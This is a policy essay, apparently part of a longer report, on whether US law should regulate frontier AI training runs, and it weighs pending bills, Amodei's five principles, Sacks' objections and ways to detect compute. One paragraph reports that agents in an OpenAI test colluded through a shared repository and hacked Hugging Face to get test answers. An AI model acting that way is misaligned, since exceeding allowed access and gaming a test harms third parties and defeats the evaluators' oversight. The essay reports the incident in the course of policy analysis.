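The FRONTIER Act has two provisions that mention development itself. One bars a large developer from developing a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid a fee. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement covers only matters such as the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives the Commerce Department no power to refuse it on safety grounds. The fine for violating this requirement is $10,000 a day, or $2.7 million over nine months, which is about one percent of the secret group's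 rent. The secret group would not owe the fine, since the requirement applies only to large developers.

The other provision lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model, whatever the developer's revenue, if the Secretary finds that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days, and a final one lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can be imprisoned for up to ten years. An order also covers later versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its answers, so a developer couldn't avoid the order by distilling the model.

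This bill is the only pending American proposal in the table that could stop the secret group's run partway through. But the Secretary would have to know about the run first, and the bill doesn't require the group or its cloud provider to report it. As introduced, the bill would also bar states from filling this gap with their own disclosure rules for catastrophic risk, though Trahan's revision would probably let them.

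The AI Kill Switch Act deals with systems in operation. The government could act under it only after an incident, with orders that include cutting off users and stopping the system from answering. The bill might also conflict with the FRONTIER Act, which would make its own emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Another law could provide an exception only by expressly referring to that section, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both bills as introduced, a company that received a shutdown order from Homeland Security could argue in court that only the Commerce Department had the power to issue it.

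## Why act at training, and whether a rule would bind those who mean to ignore it

Most of the laws and bills of the past three years apply when a developer releases a model, or after something goes wrong. Premise 5 is that this is too late to prevent some harms, and that only a rule on training could prevent them.

Defenders of the premise often start with open weights. Once a model's weights are public, a regulator can punish the developer, but nobody can recall the weights. That is a good reason to act before publication. But publication may come months after training ends, so a licence to release would be early enough for any developer that obeys the law.

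Theft of a model's weights is a better reason to act early, since it can happen long before release. In November 2026 Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company first wanted to improve its protection of the weights and the model's alignment (how closely its behaviour follows its developer's intentions). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic also trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters. A law could require similar precautions of every large developer as a condition of training, and a developer that met the condition could then train as large a model as it liked.

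A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, its own test of how well models exploit software flaws. The agents began to communicate through a software repository that their test environments shared, then worked together to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, where they expected to find some of the answers (*Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, The American Conservative). A rule on internal use would have applied, but a release licence would not, since OpenAI was not releasing anything. It is less clear whether a rule on training would have helped, although training and use overlap because models carry out tasks during reinforcement learning.

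Premise 5 fits the case of a secret group that trains a model to make a weapon much better than it fits these cases. The group never releases the model, so a rule at release never applies. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, but to enforce that law the police would have to find out that a few people were asking a computer questions in their own building. The training run is larger and easier to notice than anything the group does with the model afterward.

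| Harm | Last point at which a rule could prevent it | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes a dangerous model's weights | Just before publication | Approval to release |
| A thief copies the weights | Before the run produces weights worth stealing | Security standards for training |
| A model does damage during the developer's own tests or work | Before the model can act on real systems | Checks and containment, during training and internal use |
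| A customer misuses a model on the developer's servers | While the customer is using it | Filters, monitoring and identity checks |
| A group trains a model for a weapon and keeps it | Before the run finishes | A power to find the run and stop it |

Only the group that keeps its model gives the government a reason to stop a training run outright. For the other harms, conditions on how developers train, store, release and use their models would be enough, if developers met them.

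### The case for waiting until there is a model

Stopping a run is drastic when nearly all trained models harm nobody, and a regulator can judge a finished model better than a planned one. Suppose that companies plan 100 large models and two of them would be dangerous. Forecasts made before training might identify 80 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 20 percent of the harmless ones. Tests on the finished models might identify 90 percent and wrongly flag 5 percent. Acting on the forecasts would stop about 20 harmless models, while acting on the tests would stop about five. The tests would also catch slightly more of the dangerous models, provided that nobody had stolen or misused those models before testing.

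But waiting for test results also has drawbacks. By the time a regulator has them, the developer may have spent hundreds of millions of dollars and promised the model to customers. It will probably fight a refusal much harder than it would have fought a condition at the start. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic already believe their companies' most powerful internal models can't be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company that considers a model too dangerous to release still has to guard it, and will be tempted to use it internally.

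Testing partway through a training run, which Amodei recommended to Congress in 2023, is a reasonable compromise because the regulator has a model to examine and the developer hasn't yet spent the whole budget. But the finished model may have capabilities that the partly trained one lacks, so a good result halfway through doesn't show that the finished model will be safe.

### What Washington considered in 2026

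President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI left testing voluntary. Amodei welcomed it as an incremental step, but wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed compulsory tests (Turan, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, 2026). The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). A voluntary scheme is quick to set up and can work well while every company takes part, but Amodei has since argued that the public could be endangered if a single company broke its commitments (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026).

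In September, Reuters reported that Senate majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill with compulsory powers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises the terms. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

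The duty of care might influence how a company trains a model, but the government's power in the Senate draft applies at release. It would not cover a model that the developer did not release, which is the case where premise 5 is most convincing.

On 30 November Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gave what he called an early outline of legislation for companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News describes its five principles:

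- Developers would assess a model's risks before they started training it and before they used it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency, or testers it had licensed, would test and audit models. Following a clear procedure, the authorities could stop the release, internal use or training of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with almost the same access as employees.
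- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they didn't, the authorities could halt training or deployment.

The last principle comes closest to restricting training runs that lack safeguards. A run would be stopped if the developer's safeguards were inadequate for what the model could do, so a company with adequate safeguards could still train a very large model. In June Amodei had asked for a power over releases, and by November he wanted one over training as well. He still rejected a general halt, writing that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable".

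Some critics thought this too weak. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat, said Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would do so, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supported the outline but doubted that the assessments and audits would really constrain developers. A developer can satisfy a reporting rule without being committed to what it reports, and he pointed out that Anthropic had written one framework to comply with California's SB 53 while keeping a separate policy. His doubt matters most for the power to halt training, because officials could use that power only if the assessment, the tests or the evaluators had revealed a problem.

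### Developers who would ignore the law

One objection to a rule on training is that companies that obey the law already have safeguards, while people who want a model without them will ignore the law. If that is right, the rule would burden careful developers without stopping dangerous ones.

The objection leaves out companies that would obey a law but won't make the same sacrifice voluntarily. In his September essay, which The American Conservative quotes, Amodei argued that regulation "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". He was writing about American AI companies, and competition gives each of them a reason not to slow down alone. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose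 about half of it by waiting six weeks alone, but would keep its place if every company had to wait.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, doesn't think companies need a law to slow down. In a September post, he told Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman to "go ahead" and do it, since their two companies set the pace and needed nobody's permission. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints the post, in which he also argued that product liability gives them a strong reason to be careful. Sacks is right that a company convinced its next model is dangerous shouldn't wait for Congress. But he assumes the two leaders will stay ahead if they slow down, and Amodei's figure of a few months suggests they might not.

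Liability also works poorly for the most serious harms. A company couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, and a group building a weapon doesn't expect to face a lawsuit. Amodei wants regulation in addition to existing liability, and would keep companies liable even if they complied with the regulations.

None of this reaches a group that has decided to break the law, so a law also has to put duties on the businesses such a group relies on. Money laundering is handled this way. Nobody expects launderers to report themselves, but banks have to know their customers and tell the authorities about suspicious payments. A group that wants 20,000 advanced chips also needs suppliers, and most of them are large companies with a lot to lose.

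The supply of chips is unusually concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that AI chips require. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to the data center, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips in the next few years. Tracking new chips wouldn't account for the millions already sold.

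Cloud companies could notice a large run from their billing records while it was under way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. On H100s at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. On 20,000 chips, a warning at a tenth of that total would come after about two weeks, leaving more than four months to find out who the customer was before the run reached 10^26 operations.

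Providers can also use software to tell AI training from other work. In tests, the software was right 95 percent of the time. At that rate, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs a month would get 500 wrong. Researchers haven't systematically tested it on customers who disguise what they are doing.

A group that bought its own chips would avoid the cloud companies but would need a building, power and cooling. Satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. The 20,000 H100s in the illustration would draw about 26 megawatts, so their owner would have trouble hiding them. Their purpose would be harder to determine, because power use looks much the same whether the chips are training a model or simulating the climate. Training would also be harder to detect if it were spread over many sites.

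Better algorithms will also weaken satellite detection, and fairly soon. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 20,000 H100s nine months to train today. If the computing it needs falls tenfold a year, 10,000 H100s could do it in the same nine months about four months from now, and satellites would start to become unreliable at detecting a data center of that size. If the computing needed falls threefold a year, that point would come in about eight months. *How to Catch a GPU* also concludes, in more general terms, that as the computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips becomes impossible before tracking new ones does.

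Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the data centers for only 15 percent of the total. Between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. Even 200,000 would be enough for ten clusters the size of the one in the illustration. Most are probably used for ordinary commercial work, and an inspector with legal powers could trace many more than a research institute working from public documents.

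A nine-month run on thousands of chips needs engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal it. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements, of which five include protection for whistleblowers and only two would make computing providers check their customers. Whistleblowers are more useful against a large project whose staff don't all share its purpose than against a small group of believers.

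### How much of this is law today

American law has gone furthest on exports. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. Exporters now need a licence to send some chips to a data center abroad if Chinese-headquartered companies get a large amount of computing power from it. Kasanmascheff explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the rule can also apply to chips already in those data centers.

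Three more bills, the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, are close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last committee chairman whose agreement was needed has approved them, so congressional leaders can now attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Business Times says the bills would require closer tracking of Nvidia chips sold abroad, tighten limits on the chipmaking equipment China can buy, and ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

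| Lever | Position in US law, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports to China | In force, with tighter limits in the pending defence bill |
| Tracking of chips sold abroad | In the pending defence bill |
| Licences for overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies | In force since 19 November for certain shipments and uses |
| Licences for remote access to chips | The House has passed a bill, which is not yet law |
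| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | In Executive Order 14110, which Trump repealed |
| Reports of large training runs and computing clusters | In Executive Order 14110, which Trump repealed |
| Protection for whistleblowers at AI developers | In California's SB 53, for some employees |
| Chips that count and report their own operations | Not yet possible at the standard a law would need |

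Metering built into the chips would solve several of these problems, but leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to spread widely enough. Meanwhile, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the United States, the EU and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or detect an undeclared run.

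The gap is therefore mostly in domestic rules. The United States has rules on a Chinese company's use of a data center in Malaysia, but none requiring an American cloud company to report a secretive customer who rents 20,000 GPUs in Virginia. Congress could close much of that gap without requiring a licence for training. It would need to make large computing providers identify their customers and report very large runs, and to create a power to stop such a run, like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. Honest customers would lose little beyond some privacy.

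The rule still could not be enforced against a hostile state with its own data centers, though export controls can slow such a state down. It also could not be enforced against someone who runs a downloaded model on a few GPUs. Every lever in the table depends on a large amount of hardware, so the objection is correct for people who need very little.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets rules that suit its leading companies. In October 2025, long before Amodei's essays, Sacks accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of concealing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) recounts in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Albergotti, who has covered the industry for years, thought Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

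Sacks repeated the charge after the November essay, this time arguing mostly about costs. He wrote that assessments, audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a big laboratory can spread over a single family of models, but that they don't work for the "long tail of small custom models" that businesses are now building. This argument is serious whatever anyone's motives are. A $5 million audit is trivial for a company that spends $50 billion a year on computing, but could put one that spends $20 million out of business.

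The threshold determines how far the argument applies. Amodei's outline is for companies at or near the frontier. Sacks says that Anthropic's lobbyists have been promoting a bill in Congress that would set the threshold at 10^25 operations, about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 used to train leading models (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). He had also complained about the bill in October, but allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)).

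If Sacks has described the bill correctly, he is right that it would cover many developers besides the leaders. A dozen developers had already passed 10^25 operations by mid-2025. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a South Korean article sympathetic to Sacks, suggests that a threshold of 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies. But the largest training run with a public estimate, Grok 4, used about half of that. A 10^27 threshold would therefore miss every model whose computing outsiders have estimated, and would depend on companies to admit that they had passed it.

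Sacks also warned that a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model trained with 10^25 operations would "presumably" inherit all the duties. Lawmakers can avoid that bad result by counting only the computing a company adds, roughly as the EU does. The fixed costs are harder to address, but Congress can limit the expensive duties to rich companies, provided that the cheap ones, such as reporting a large run, apply to everyone above the threshold.

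Another concern is who does the inspecting. The American Conservative argues that METR, an evaluator Amodei favours, has financial and family connections to Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. It is fair to be suspicious of a company that chooses and pays its own inspector. Amodei's outline partly addresses this by assigning the compulsory tests to government agencies or testers they have licensed, and Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Neither arrangement rules out capture, since licensed testers would still need customers.

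### Open research

Rules on AI could burden university researchers, hobbyists and small companies that share their work. A training threshold of 10^26 operations would spare nearly all of them. But they depend on other people's open weights, which they can study and adapt without permission. A rule on release therefore threatens open research more than a rule on training does. An agency that had to approve publication might reasonably refuse it for a model it would allow on a company's own servers, where the company could still withdraw the model.

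Losing open models would hurt outside researchers, who need the weights to find out how a model works and where its safeguards fail. It would also hurt competition. The American Conservative suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term challenge to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives those companies a reason to favor rules that hold open models back.

As VandeHei and Allen note, exempting smaller open models wouldn't remove the conflict, because safety advocates worry about exactly those models. The best answer is probably to keep rules on open models narrow, requiring developers to test whether a model helps with weapons before publishing it, but not to get a general licence. Even then, some useful models would stay private.

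### The lead over China

In August 2026 Sacks called Amodei's plans a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expected a backlog of models awaiting tests, and pointed out that federal agencies can take years to approve aircraft and medicines. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him as saying "China's gonna win if we do this." He also thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Trump has likewise cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

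Amodei shares the fear, which is one of his reasons for opposing a pause. He replies that the United States can be somewhat cautious if it protects its lead in other ways. According to InfoCom, he would block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centers, guard model weights and algorithmic secrets, and act against distillation.

The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading closed models by about four to seven months on hacking tasks. If Chinese laboratories are that far behind in general, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed American progress by its full length, one wait would use up roughly a quarter to three-quarters of the American lead. That would be a large loss, especially if it recurred with every generation of models. The actual loss should be smaller, because companies could do other work during the wait. In its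 own trial of a 14-day wait, for example, Anthropic can still use a model for security and safety research if it considers the model safe for internal use.

The waiting period has less to do with weapons than any other part of Amodei's outline, since he designed it to keep AI from improving itself without human involvement. The parts that matter most against an engineered weapon take less time. Developers can test for dangerous abilities while they make other preparations for release, and reporting a training run takes an afternoon. Strong protection for the model weights would help the United States keep its lead, because a Chinese laboratory that stole a frontier model would catch up in a day.

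The China objection is therefore a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone, but a weak one against most of the safeguards in dispute. It is hard to predict whether Congress will separate the two. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and could pass a bill, but the White House may respond coolly, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.
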